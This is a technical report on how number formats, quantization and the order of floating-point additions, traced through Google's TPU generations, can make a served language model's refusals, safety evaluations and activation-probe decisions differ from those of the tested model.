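# Low-precision arithmetic and the reliability of safety computations in deployed AI models

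## Number formats and safety-relevant computations

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a prompt. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, following a rule called a numeric format. Developers commonly train and test models in 16-bit formats. Whoever serves the model to users has good reasons to use lower precision, meaning fewer bits per number, because the model then takes up less memory, and a model that fits on fewer chips costs less to run. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), of the software company Abacus.AI, write in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* that the low-precision release of an open model is typically the one people deploy.

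A developer may test a model in one number format, find that it refuses dangerous requests often enough, and then serve it in another format, where the test result may not hold. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, call this difference between the tested system and the served one a "deployment gap" and warn that it can undermine safety guarantees as well as performance claims. Checking that the served version still writes and reasons well is not enough to establish that it is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression method, using 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure. For every pair, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Safety therefore has to be tested separately, and the test has to specify the number format.

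### How a format stores a number

A floating-point format divides the bits of a number into three fields. One sign bit marks the number as positive or negative. The exponent bits select a power of two, and the fraction bits (many authors say "mantissa") place the number somewhere between that power and the next. In the notation of *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026), the value is

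x = (−1)^s × m × 2^e

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent and m, for all but the numbers nearest zero, is at least 1 and less than 2. Because m then always begins with a 1, the format stores only the digits after it.

More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits put neighbouring values closer together. With k fraction bits, the gap just above 1 is 2^−k. The gap doubles at every power of two, so it stays roughly in proportion to the number. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive values in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Google proposed for neural networks. A result that falls between two of them has to be rounded to one or the other.

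| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Largest finite value | Gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^−23 just above 1 (about 0.00001%) |
| float16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 2^−10 just above 1 (about 0.1%) |
| bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^−7 just above 1 (about 0.8%) |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 2^−3 just above 1 (12.5%) |
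| FP8, E5M2 version | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 2^−2 just above 1 (25%) |
| int8 | none: an integer from −128 to 127 | 127 × the scale factor | one scale factor everywhere |

float16 and bfloat16 take up the same memory and divide it differently. Higham puts bfloat16 at about three decimal digits of precision and float16 at roughly four, but bfloat16 has float32's enormous range and float16 stops at 65,504. That ceiling can matter. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Google's Gemma-3-4B model in float16 and saw its internal values pass the limit. At three of the four depths that Khatri recorded, every value turned into NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), and so did every output score. A failure like that is at least easy to notice. The small errors from bfloat16's missing fraction bits leave a model that works and gives slightly different numbers.

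With 8 bits, range becomes a problem for nearly every kind of value. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), the joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, recommends E4M3 for weights and for the values computed during a run, and E5M2 for the gradients used in training. Before converting an array to FP8, software multiplies it by a scale factor chosen to put the largest entry near the top of the range, then divides the factor out afterwards.

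The int8 format has no exponent. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) represents a real value as a scale times an integer, plus an optional offset. The representable values are therefore evenly spaced, so rounding errors are relatively larger for small values than for large ones. If the largest weight in an array is 2.54, a scale of 0.02 covers the array, and a weight of 0.013 rounds to 0.02. If the same array also contains an outlier of 25.4, the scale rises to 0.2 and the small weight rounds to zero.

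Two 8-bit formats can differ widely in accuracy. Micikevicius and colleagues converted models trained in 16 bits to int8 and to E4M3, an FP8 format. BERT Base, an older language model, scored 88.19 on a question-answering test in 16 bits, 88.09 in E4M3 and 76.89 in int8. The researchers proposed FP8 themselves and were comparing it with a rival. The int8 result also depends on how they chose the scale factors, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain an eleven-point gap. Four-bit formats are coarser still. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, as Sandha and colleagues describe it, numbers are grouped into blocks that share a scale, and each number in a block can only be zero or one of seven magnitudes, positive or negative.

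### From a prompt to an answer

To answer a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model's layers then transform these lists in sequence, each layer working on the previous layer's output. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies the incoming numbers by the layer's weights and adds up the products, often thousands for a single output number. The intermediate results are called activations.

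After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software takes the token with the highest score. Otherwise, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

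Engineers call the pass over the prompt "prefill" and the token-by-token generation that follows "decoding". Two systems with slightly different arithmetic process identical text during prefill, but during decoding each system also takes the tokens it has already generated as input, so their inputs differ once they have generated different tokens.

Saying that a model "runs in bfloat16" doesn't fully specify its number formats, because the stored weights, multiplication inputs, running sum and saved activations can each use a different one. According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, matrix multiplication on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) by default takes bfloat16 inputs and adds up the products in float32. The same page specifies that TPUs convert float32 to bfloat16 by rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to the even neighbour, and by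 setting the very smallest numbers to zero. The FP8 proposal, by contrast, leaves the rounding rule to whoever builds the hardware or software, so two chips that support FP8 can round differently.

Sandha and colleagues found that a single mismatched operation between their training and inference software could change a model's loss, the error measure that training reduces, by more than their fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning changed the loss by a few ten-thousandths of a unit per token. They served the bfloat16 model with vLLM, a widely used inference engine (the software that loads a model and answers requests). They followed NVIDIA's recipe, which keeps the cached results for earlier tokens in FP8, but their training software did not do this.

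### Where safety enters the computation

The model's own refusal is a sequence of tokens chosen during decoding, with no separate refusal score to compare across formats. Training has made certain openings, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", more probable after a harmful request. A numerical change affects the refusal when it changes which token is chosen, and it matters most early in the reply because the rest continues from the opening.

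Many deployed systems add a check outside the model's own reply. It may be a classifier, which is a second model that reads the prompt or the answer and has its own numeric format. Or it may be an activation probe, a much smaller classifier that takes the main model's activations as input. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A small shift in the sum changes the decision only when the sum is close to the threshold, as when a shift from 0.501 to 0.499 lets a request through at a threshold of 0.5.

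Probes need little extra compute because the model already computes the activations, and Khatri notes that companies now run them in production to detect misuse. Developers usually train a probe once, on activations from one setup, and then apply it under whatever batch size and precision the server uses. The probe's verdict can change because the activations for the same text differ slightly or because the model generated different text. Khatri rightly measures these effects separately, since better arithmetic inside the probe doesn't stop the model from generating different text.

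In a safety evaluation, the evaluator runs the model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, labels each reply, often with another model as the judge, and reports a rate such as the share of harmful requests refused. Suppose a new number format changes 30 of 1,000 replies from refusal to compliance and 30 others from compliance to refusal. Each changed label is a flip. The churn, or share of inputs that flip in either direction, is 6 percent, while the shift, or net change in the refusal rate, is zero. Someone who sees only the two refusal rates will conclude that nothing changed, even though the model now answers 30 requests that it refused in the tested format.

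Real measurements also show that a change in the overall rate can understate how many individual answers changed. Pape and colleagues compared inference engines on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower with the Ollama engine than with the reference engine, but the model gave a different answer on 27.4 percent of the problems. The rate itself can also change substantially. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of whether models use knowledge of later events in decisions set at an earlier date, ran the same weights at three serving precisions. Its main effect was 19.3 percentage points in the FP8 reference run and 5.6 at another precision. Repeat runs varied considerably, so *HindsightBench* treats the drop as borderline evidence. Its practical rule, that audit results should state the serving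 precision, does not depend on the exact size of the drop.

### Three numerical changes

Discussions of "precision" tend to run together three changes that do different things to a model.

In the mildest case, the stored weights stay the same and only the 16-bit format of the computation changes. float32 can represent every bfloat16 value exactly, so converting upward only adds sixteen zero bits. float16 has three more fraction bits than bfloat16, so it can also hold bfloat16 weights exactly if they fall within its normal range. However, the values computed from those weights are rounded differently. This change of format happens routinely when a model moves between kinds of hardware. Google Cloud says users can deploy a model trained on TPUs on CPUs or GPUs without extensive manual conversion.

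The second change alters the order of the arithmetic but not the number format. A server processes requests from different users together in a batch. The number of requests affects how a kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, splits a long sum into pieces. Because rounding happens along the way, a different split can give a slightly different total, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Users do not control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), notes that the effect arises on CPUs and TPUs as well as GPUs. Swapping one kernel for another has the same effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the code for one type of operation, inside a single engine and got different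 text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

Changing the batch size can affect a model's activations at least as much as changing the number format. In Khatri's measurements of Gemma-3-4B, changing the batch size within bfloat16 moved the activations by a median of 0.49 percent, and going from float32 to bfloat16 at a fixed batch size moved them by 0.44 percent. The difference is small and comes from one model on one type of NVIDIA GPU, so it may not hold for TPUs or larger models. The effect of batch size also depends on the format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the DeepSeek model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

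Comparisons between engines need more care, because engines differ in more than arithmetic. Pape and colleagues kept the weights, the float16 format and the GPU fixed, and found that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. They also found a 16.6-point gap in mathematics, but traced much of it to settings unrelated to rounding. By default, Ollama inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words; turning off the penalty recovered 11.67 points. Similar settings may have affected the jailbreak figure, so it is better read as the effect of changing engines than of changing arithmetic.

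The third change, quantization to 8 or 4 bits, is the only one that alters the values of the weights. The served model is then similar but not identical to the tested one, and how similar depends on the quantization method as well as the bit count. Verma finds that quantized versions behave differently across tasks and conversion tools, so a label like "INT4" does not identify a specific model.

Small corrections to a model's weights are especially likely to be lost in rounding. Sandha and colleagues fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and then rounded the adjusted weights into its release formats. Measured by its overall size, 34 percent of the adjustment survived in bfloat16 and 7 percent in NVIDIA's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release. None of the weights stored in 4 bits changed. The adjustment was for coding, but whether a weight changes depends on the size of its update relative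 to the gap between neighboring values in the format, not on the update's purpose. A light fine-tune meant to repair a refusal could therefore be lost in the same way, so the quantized model would need its own test to show whether the repair survived.

A customer may not know which version of a model is answering. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers a host that claims to serve a float16 model but actually serves an int8 or 4-bit version. A check calibrated on the float16 version caught the substitution reliably for three of the four models tested. For the smallest, Qwen-1.5B, the check caught the int8 version in 45 percent of cases on general text and under 4 percent on code, with false alarms held to 1 percent.

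## The TPU's change from 8-bit integers to bfloat16

Google designed its first Tensor Processing Unit, TPUv1, to run neural networks already trained on other machines. The project began in 2013, after Google projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing load on its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which entered service in 2015 and multiplied 8-bit integers. Its successor switched to bfloat16. Later TPUs brought back 8-bit formats alongside bfloat16, and Google added a 4-bit format in 2026. Each change affected how closely the numbers in a served model could match those in the model its developers had trained and tested.

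### Running a trained network in 8-bit integers

The core of TPUv1 is a 256 by 256 grid of 65,536 multiply-accumulate units. In each cycle, a unit multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running total. Counting the multiplication and addition as separate operations, the grid's peak speed is 92 trillion operations a second at 700 million cycles a second. The chip holds a block of weights in the grid and streams activations across it. This saves energy by reducing reads from a large on-chip memory, which take far more power than the arithmetic.

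The product of two 8-bit integers fits in 16 bits, and TPUv1 adds these products in 32-bit accumulators. The largest product of two signed 8-bit integers is 128 × 128 = 16,384, so an accumulator has room for more than 130,000 products of that size, and a typical sum has at most a few thousand terms. Integer addition involves no rounding within that limit, so the total is exact and doesn't depend on the order in which the chip adds the terms, unlike a floating-point total.

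All of TPUv1's rounding came from converting real numbers to integers. Virtually all training at the time used floating point, so engineers had to quantize a network before the chip could run it. For the weights, they could take the scale factor from the largest weight in an array. Activations are harder, because they do not exist until the network runs. The usual method is to feed sample inputs through the floating-point network, record the range of values in each layer and choose a scale factor to cover it. The chip then works only with the integers, and the result stands for a real number once software or hardware multiplies the scale factors back in:

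Σ w·x ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ q_w·q_x

Here w and x are the real weights and activations, s_w and s_x are their scale factors, and q_w and q_x are the integers.

With a scale of 0.01, the weights 0.50 and −0.31 become exactly 50 and −31. With a scale of 0.03, the activations 1.30 and 0.90 become 43 and 30, the first rounded from 43.3. The integer sum is 50 × 43 − 31 × 30 = 1,220, which represents 0.366, while the true answer is 0.371. If the next layer also takes 8-bit inputs, the result must be rounded again, to 0.36 with a scale of 0.02. The error is larger when an activation is too large for the scale. The largest activation that this scale can represent is 127 × 0.03 = 3.81, so an activation of 5 would be reduced to 3.81. This is most likely to happen with an input unlike any of the samples used to choose the scale factors, which is a reason to include hostile and unusual prompts in those samples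 for a model that must refuse some requests.

TPUv1 could also handle 16-bit integers, but it ran at half speed if either the weights or the activations had 16 bits, and at quarter speed if both did. Developers therefore had a strong reason to make their models work with 8-bit integers.

Jouppi and colleagues wrote that 8-bit integers were "usually good enough" for inference (running a trained network), but their benchmarks measured speed and power, not accuracy. The benchmarks covered six production networks with between 5 million and 100 million weights, including the search-ranking system RankBrain and part of Google's translation system. Experience with these networks is weak evidence that 8-bit integers are good enough for today's language models, which are many times larger. Even then, converting a model to 8-bit integers could be difficult. Norman Jouppi, one of the TPU's lead designers,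 recalled in a conference talk that subtle quantization problems had delayed one model's release by months (Jouppi (2024), in *ML*). He gave this as an example of the accuracy problems that matter to demanding customers such as Google's advertising business.

### Training and the choice of bfloat16

By late 2014, while TPUv1 was still being fabricated, Google's engineers had decided that the bottleneck was training new models rather than running finished ones. TPUv2, which Google deployed in 2017, could do both. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) explains that training is harder for a chip than inference, partly because it needs more dynamic range than int8 offers.

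Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero magnitudes that a format can hold. It is about 127 to 1 for int8 with a single scale factor and roughly 10^76 to 1 for bfloat16. The difference matters because training makes a very large number of small corrections to the weights. It calculates each correction from a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if a weight changed slightly. According to *The Design Process for Google's Training Chips*, the fuller account that Norrie's team published in 2021, inference tolerates int8 relatively easily, but training is more sensitive because small gradients accumulate in the weight updates.

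Suppose the largest gradient in an array is 0.127. An int8 scale factor of 0.001 covers the array, but every gradient smaller than 0.0005 rounds to zero. A thousand such gradients in the same direction should change a weight noticeably, but after rounding they have no effect.

According to Jouppi, the standard 16-bit format, float16, didn't have enough range. To save storage, Google's software already kept only the upper 16 bits of each float32 number. This format preserved float32's full range, and Google's programmers called it "Brain Float 16", or bfloat16. The designers of TPUv2 built hardware that multiplied bfloat16 numbers directly.

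TPUv2 multiplies bfloat16 numbers and adds the products in float32. A bfloat16 number has 8 significant bits, counting the implied leading 1, so the product of two has at most 16. Float32 holds 24, so the multiplication is exact unless the result is too large or too small for the format. Rounding happens when the chip converts a value to bfloat16 and when it adds a product to the running total. TPUv1, which used integers, had only the conversion error. In TPUv2, the order of the additions could also affect the answer.

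Jouppi says the new arithmetic gave results identical to those from Google's existing software. He also says TPUv2 gave better results because it rounded to the nearest bfloat16 value, whereas the software cut off the extra bits. Both claims can't be literally true of a whole computation. He probably means that TPUv2's multiplication and addition matched the software's whenever the bfloat16 inputs were the same.

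*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes TPUv2 as the first neural-network accelerator to depart from the IEEE floating-point standard. Google had found that for neural networks "range was more important than precision." But if a weight is stored in bfloat16, any correction smaller than about 0.2 percent of its value is lost to rounding, even if the format can represent the correction by itself. Training software therefore commonly keeps a float32 copy of the weights and applies the corrections to that copy. Saving the finished model in bfloat16 can still erase small corrections, as it did with much of Sandha and colleagues' fine-tune.

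Energy was the other consideration. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, a 2021 paper by Jouppi and other Google engineers about a later chip, gives the energy per operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process.

| Operation | int8 | bfloat16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.07 pJ | 0.21 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| Add | 0.007 pJ | 0.11 pJ | 0.38 pJ |

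A multiplier circuit shrinks quickly as precision falls because it combines every significant bit of one number with every significant bit of the other. Float32 requires 24 × 24 = 576 combinations, while bfloat16 requires 8 × 8 = 64. Dropping fraction bits therefore saves much more circuitry than dropping exponent bits, which the hardware only has to add.

The TPU multiplies in one format and adds in another, so its energy use combines figures from different columns. At these rates, one step of TPUv2's method, a bfloat16 multiplication followed by a float32 addition, would take 0.59 pJ. Doing both in float32 would take 1.69 pJ. One step of TPUv1's method, an 8-bit integer multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition at 0.03 pJ, would take 0.10 pJ. TPUv2's method would therefore use about two-thirds less energy than float32 alone, but about six times as much as TPUv1's. Most of the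 0.59 pJ goes to the addition, which is done in float32 to keep the total accurate.

These ratios are only a guide to the actual chips, since TPUv2 used an older, 16-nanometre process. They also leave out the energy used to move data. According to Jouppi's talk, control logic, memory and register accesses use more energy than arithmetic when conventional processors multiply matrices. A grid like the TPU's is designed mainly to reduce that energy use.

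### Serving a model in its training format

Once a TPU could both train and serve models in bfloat16, developers no longer had to quantize a model before release. Google let them serve in bfloat16 even on the TPUv4i, a chip built specifically for inference. TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details* contrasts this with competing inference chips, whose makers emphasised int8 speed. Google saw an accuracy benefit in serving models in the same floating-point formats used to train them.

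Two of the ten lessons in the TPUv4i paper explain the decision. The first is that some inference tasks need floating-point arithmetic. A reader's summary, *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), mentions the paper's example of cropping an image along an outline, where quantization causes visible errors. The paper concludes that a chip may offer quantization but should not require it. The example shows that quantization can damage a particular application even if it is harmless for most, and a developer would have to test that application to find out. One image task doesn't show how common such failures are.

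The second lesson is backwards ML compatibility, Google's term for the principle that a new TPU should give exactly the same training and inference results as earlier ones. According to Jouppi's talk, training and serving then use the same software, a model that trains well should also serve well, and exceptional cases such as overflow behave the same way. He quotes a colleague, Luiz Barroso, who wanted to "train models overnight and deploy them the next day" without involving a machine-learning specialist. If the results were exactly the same, a safety evaluation on the training chips would also hold on the serving chips, at least for the same software and inputs.

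Using the same formats on every chip is necessary for identical results but not sufficient. Floating-point totals depend on the order of the additions, and a new chip tends to add in a different order, partly because the size of the multiplication grid changes. TPUv2 has grids of 128 by 128 units, and Ironwood, the seventh generation, has grids of 256 by 256 for bfloat16. A sum of 4,096 products naturally divides into 32 groups of 128 on the older chip and 16 groups of 256 on the newer one. The rounded partial totals differ, so the final totals can differ in their last bits.

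Google could have forced its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, to use the same order of additions on every generation of chip. That would have slowed the newer chips, so the designers did not promise bit-identical results. Instead, they used similar compilers for each generation and made the new chips look similar to the compiler. The 2021 summary calls this explanation "pretty vague", and the criticism has some merit, because a similar compiler makes a similar order of additions likely but can't guarantee the same one.

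Jouppi also says in his slides that models could train on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs and "all get the same results." Because those processors add numbers in very different orders, it is believable that the trained models were equal in quality, but not that they were identical in every bit. Equal quality was presumably enough for most of Google's products, but it is a weaker assurance for a refusal or a probe score close to its threshold.

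Google does require exact repeatability in a narrower setting. Jouppi and colleagues list "strict deterministic repeatability" among the features that make TPU supercomputers dependable, and say it helps engineers test the system and detect failures. These failures include silent data corruption, in which a slightly defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. If a calculation should always give the same bits, a repeat that gives different bits exposes the defect. Ironwood automates part of this checking by rerunning randomly chosen operations during idle moments and comparing the results.

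This kind of repeatability means that the same program with the same inputs gives the same output on working hardware. It doesn't cover changes to the compiler version, chip or batch size, any of which can change the program. Software can also mix formats in between even when both ends use bfloat16, as happened in a 2025 fault on the TPUs serving Anthropic's Claude models.

### The return of 8-bit formats

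After Google switched the TPU to floating point, int8 returned within a few generations. The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations a second. The int8 rates after TPUv1, and both rates for v5e and Trillium, come from Google Cloud's product documentation. The bfloat16 and FP8 rates for the other chips up to Ironwood come from Jouppi and colleagues (2026), and those for the eighth generation come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

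| Chip | Year | bfloat16 | Narrower format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv1 | 2015 | none | int8: 92 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | none listed |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | none listed |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | int8: 275 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 197 | int8: 393 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | int8: 918 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 918 | int8: 1,836 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | FP8: 4,614 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | not given | FP4: 12,600 |
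| TPU 8i | 2026 | not given | FP4: 10,100 |

On TPU v4, int8 ran no faster than bfloat16, so its main advantage was that it took up half the memory. From v5e onwards, int8 was also about twice as fast.

Google also used int8 for training, even though it had originally seemed unsuitable for that job. AIPressRoom reposted results for AQT, Google's software for quantized training, on TPU v5e. For a 16-billion-parameter model, one training step took 9,054 milliseconds in bfloat16 and 7,268 in int8. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the times were 11,798 and 8,431 milliseconds. Int8 was about 25 percent faster for the smaller model and 40 percent faster for the larger one, and the difference in training loss was "almost indistinguishable". These results are consistent with the argument about dynamic range, because software can supply much of the range that int8 lacks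 by giving each group of numbers its own scale factor and recalculating it as training goes on. But training loss is a quality measure, so a near-equal loss doesn't replace a safety test.

FP8 gives each number its own exponent, so it depends less on well-chosen scale factors than int8 does. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies Ironwood as the first TPU with native FP8. Jouppi and colleagues list an 8-bit floating-point rate for the earlier v5p, but it equals the bfloat16 rate. The v5p could probably store numbers in 8 bits but had to widen them before multiplying, which would have saved memory but not arithmetic time. Their table has no int8 figures for any chip, so it doesn't show whether Ironwood still handles int8 at full speed.

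Narrower formats account for a good part of the reported growth in TPU performance. Jouppi and colleagues report a hundredfold rise in peak speed per chip from TPU v2 to Ironwood, but this compares bfloat16 on the old chip with the 8-bit format FP8 on the new one. The rise in bfloat16 alone is fiftyfold. A customer who wants the full advertised speed has to use FP8.

Saving memory is another reason to use fewer bits. The weights of a model with 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes in bfloat16, more than the 192 gibibytes (about 206 gigabytes) of memory on an Ironwood chip. In FP8 they take up 120 gigabytes and fit on one chip. Moving data can also limit speed more than arithmetic does, as it did for four of the six networks Google tested on TPUv1. Gupta and Mugazambi, both of Google Cloud, give the same reason for adding the 4-bit floating-point format FP4 to the TPU 8t in April 2026.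 FP4 halves the data again and doubles the speed of the multiplication unit.

Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 does this "while maintaining accuracy for large models", but their article includes no test results to support this. Jouppi has set a demanding standard for accuracy. He warned in a 2024 talk that when a company serves a large language model at reduced precision, "one mistake in a million can make the news." In *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), he gave the figure as one in a billion. Ordinary benchmarks with a few thousand questions can't detect errors that rare, and neither can most safety evaluations.

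The chip's name is not enough to tell which of these formats a model uses. Google quotes FP4 speeds for both TPU 8t, which is mainly for training, and TPU 8i, which is mainly for serving, but whoever deploys the model decides whether to use FP4.

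## Rounding error and the order of additions

A chip can lose accuracy both when it stores a number and when it adds numbers. Google's move from 8-bit integers to bfloat16 greatly reduced the loss from storing small values. But it also made results harder to reproduce exactly, because floating-point sums, unlike integer sums, are rounded and can change with the order of the additions.

### Storing a single number

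Suppose the largest entry in an array is 1, and two other entries are 0.9 and 0.01. In int8 the scale factor is 1/127, or about 0.00787, and each entry is stored as a whole number of steps of that size. The entry 0.9 is 114.3 steps, which rounds to 114, and 0.01 is 1.27 steps, which rounds to 1. In bfloat16 the gap between neighbouring values shrinks as the values get smaller, from 1/256 just below 1 to about 0.00006 near 0.01.

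| True value | Stored in int8 | Error | Stored in bfloat16 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8976 | 0.26% | 0.8984 | 0.17% |
| 0.01 | 0.00787 | 21% | 0.01001 | 0.10% |

The two formats are about equally accurate near the top of the range. Near the bottom, int8 is off by a fifth, and it rounds anything smaller than about 0.0039 to zero.

These percentages can make int8 look worse than it is. Its absolute errors on the two values are about the same, 0.0024 and 0.0021, and the error in a sum depends on the absolute errors of its terms. So a 21 percent error in one small weight does little harm. Int8 does more damage when thousands of small values matter together, or when one outlier makes the scale coarser for all the others.

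### Adding in a different order

Just above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between two of them, and the rule for ties sends it back to 256. Adding another 1 does the same. But if the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative. The grouping of the terms can change the result because the chip rounds after each step. Yuan and colleagues give an example with numbers closer in size to those inside a model. In bfloat16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 comes to 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first. If the 1 is added earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1. In float32, both orders give the same result.

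The order of additions can affect the rounding error more in longer sums. A chip that added 4,096 ones one at a time in bfloat16 would get stuck at 256. If it added them in 64 groups of 64 and then added the group totals, it would get the correct sum, 4,096.

*CertiSum* (2026), which describes a method for training models with bit-identical results on different platforms, gives the standard formula for a single addition:

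fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here fl(a + b) is the computed result, δ is the relative error from rounding, and u is the largest value that δ can take. For bfloat16, u is 2^−8, or about 0.4 percent. For float32 it is 2^−24, or about 0.000006 percent. When a chip adds n terms one after another, the earliest terms go through n − 1 roundings. As long as n × u is small, the total error is therefore at most about

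(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

For 4,096 terms in float32, this limit is 0.024 percent of the summed sizes of the terms. Real errors are usually much smaller because some roundings go up and others go down. If the rounding directions are effectively random, the error grows with the square root of n, which gives about 0.0004 percent. For bfloat16 the same limit would be 1,600 percent, which guarantees nothing, and the sum of ones shows that large errors can happen. This is why TPUs and GPUs multiply in bfloat16 but add in float32.

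The limit on the rounding error depends on the sizes of the terms, not the size of the total. If large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the small total can have a large relative error, even in float32.

### What float32 accumulation leaves behind

In float32, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in either order. At 16,777,216, neighbouring float32 values are 2 apart, so adding 1 twice leaves the total unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The order of additions can also change the last digits of much smaller totals.

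In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured these leftover differences by running seven float32 matrix multiplications with identical inputs on three types of NVIDIA GPU. None of the seven produced bit-identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed, but the largest differences were 0.00003 to 0.0005 percent of the output's scale. These differences are roughly ten thousand times smaller than bfloat16's rounding error.

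Part of the variation between GPUs comes from the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how the matrix units of NVIDIA's A100 add eight products to the running total in one step. The units align the numbers with the largest one and cut off any bits outside a 26-bit window. Other GPU generations do this differently, so two chips can give different totals even if the software groups the terms in the same way.

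Differences this small matter mainly because a kernel usually converts its results back to 16 bits before saving them, instead of keeping them in float32. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions that the main kernels run on an A100, and compared the error from the arithmetic with the error from this final conversion. The conversion accounted for nearly all of the error in almost every important kernel. Attention was the exception, because its kernel used TF32, an NVIDIA format with only ten fraction bits, even when they had nominally set the model to float32.

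Most tiny differences between float32 totals disappear in the conversion to bfloat16, because both totals round to the same value. Occasionally a rounding boundary lies between them. The totals 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 differ by less than a millionth, but the first rounds to 1 and the second to 1.0078. Float32 accumulation therefore makes differences in the saved results rare, but any that remain are as large as a full bfloat16 step.

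The gap between neighboring bfloat16 values contains 65,536 float32 steps, so two totals that are one float32 step apart have about a 1 in 65,536 chance of rounding to different bfloat16 values. If a model computed a million totals per token, and changing the order of additions shifted each by one float32 step, roughly 15 would round differently. The next layer uses the changed values in all of its sums, so the difference spreads.

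Zhu and colleagues found that the error grew roughly exponentially with depth in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Each layer adds rounding error to the error already present in the previous layer's output and in the saved results for earlier tokens. Just before the output scores, the mean squared error was 0.0013 in bfloat16 and 0.000026 in float16, which is 50 times smaller. Float16 has three more fraction bits, which make each rounding error eight times smaller, so the squared error would be expected to be 64 times smaller. The number of fraction bits therefore explains most of the difference between the two formats.

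### Exact sums in integers

An int8 multiplication unit avoids these problems during addition. As on TPUv1, the order of additions doesn't affect the total unless the 32-bit accumulator overflows, which takes more than 131,000 products of the largest possible size. Sums in language models are far below this limit. In *The Integer Alibi*, a study of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Chen (2026) found that the largest total was about 1/900 of the limit.

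Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested this on Raspberry Pi computers. They ran a small image classifier on one processor with two different sets of kernels. In float32, the outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, although the predicted labels stayed the same. In int8, every output matched to the last bit. They then ran two larger int8 classifiers on two processors that almost certainly used different instructions for the multiplications. All outputs matched again, on 500 images per model.

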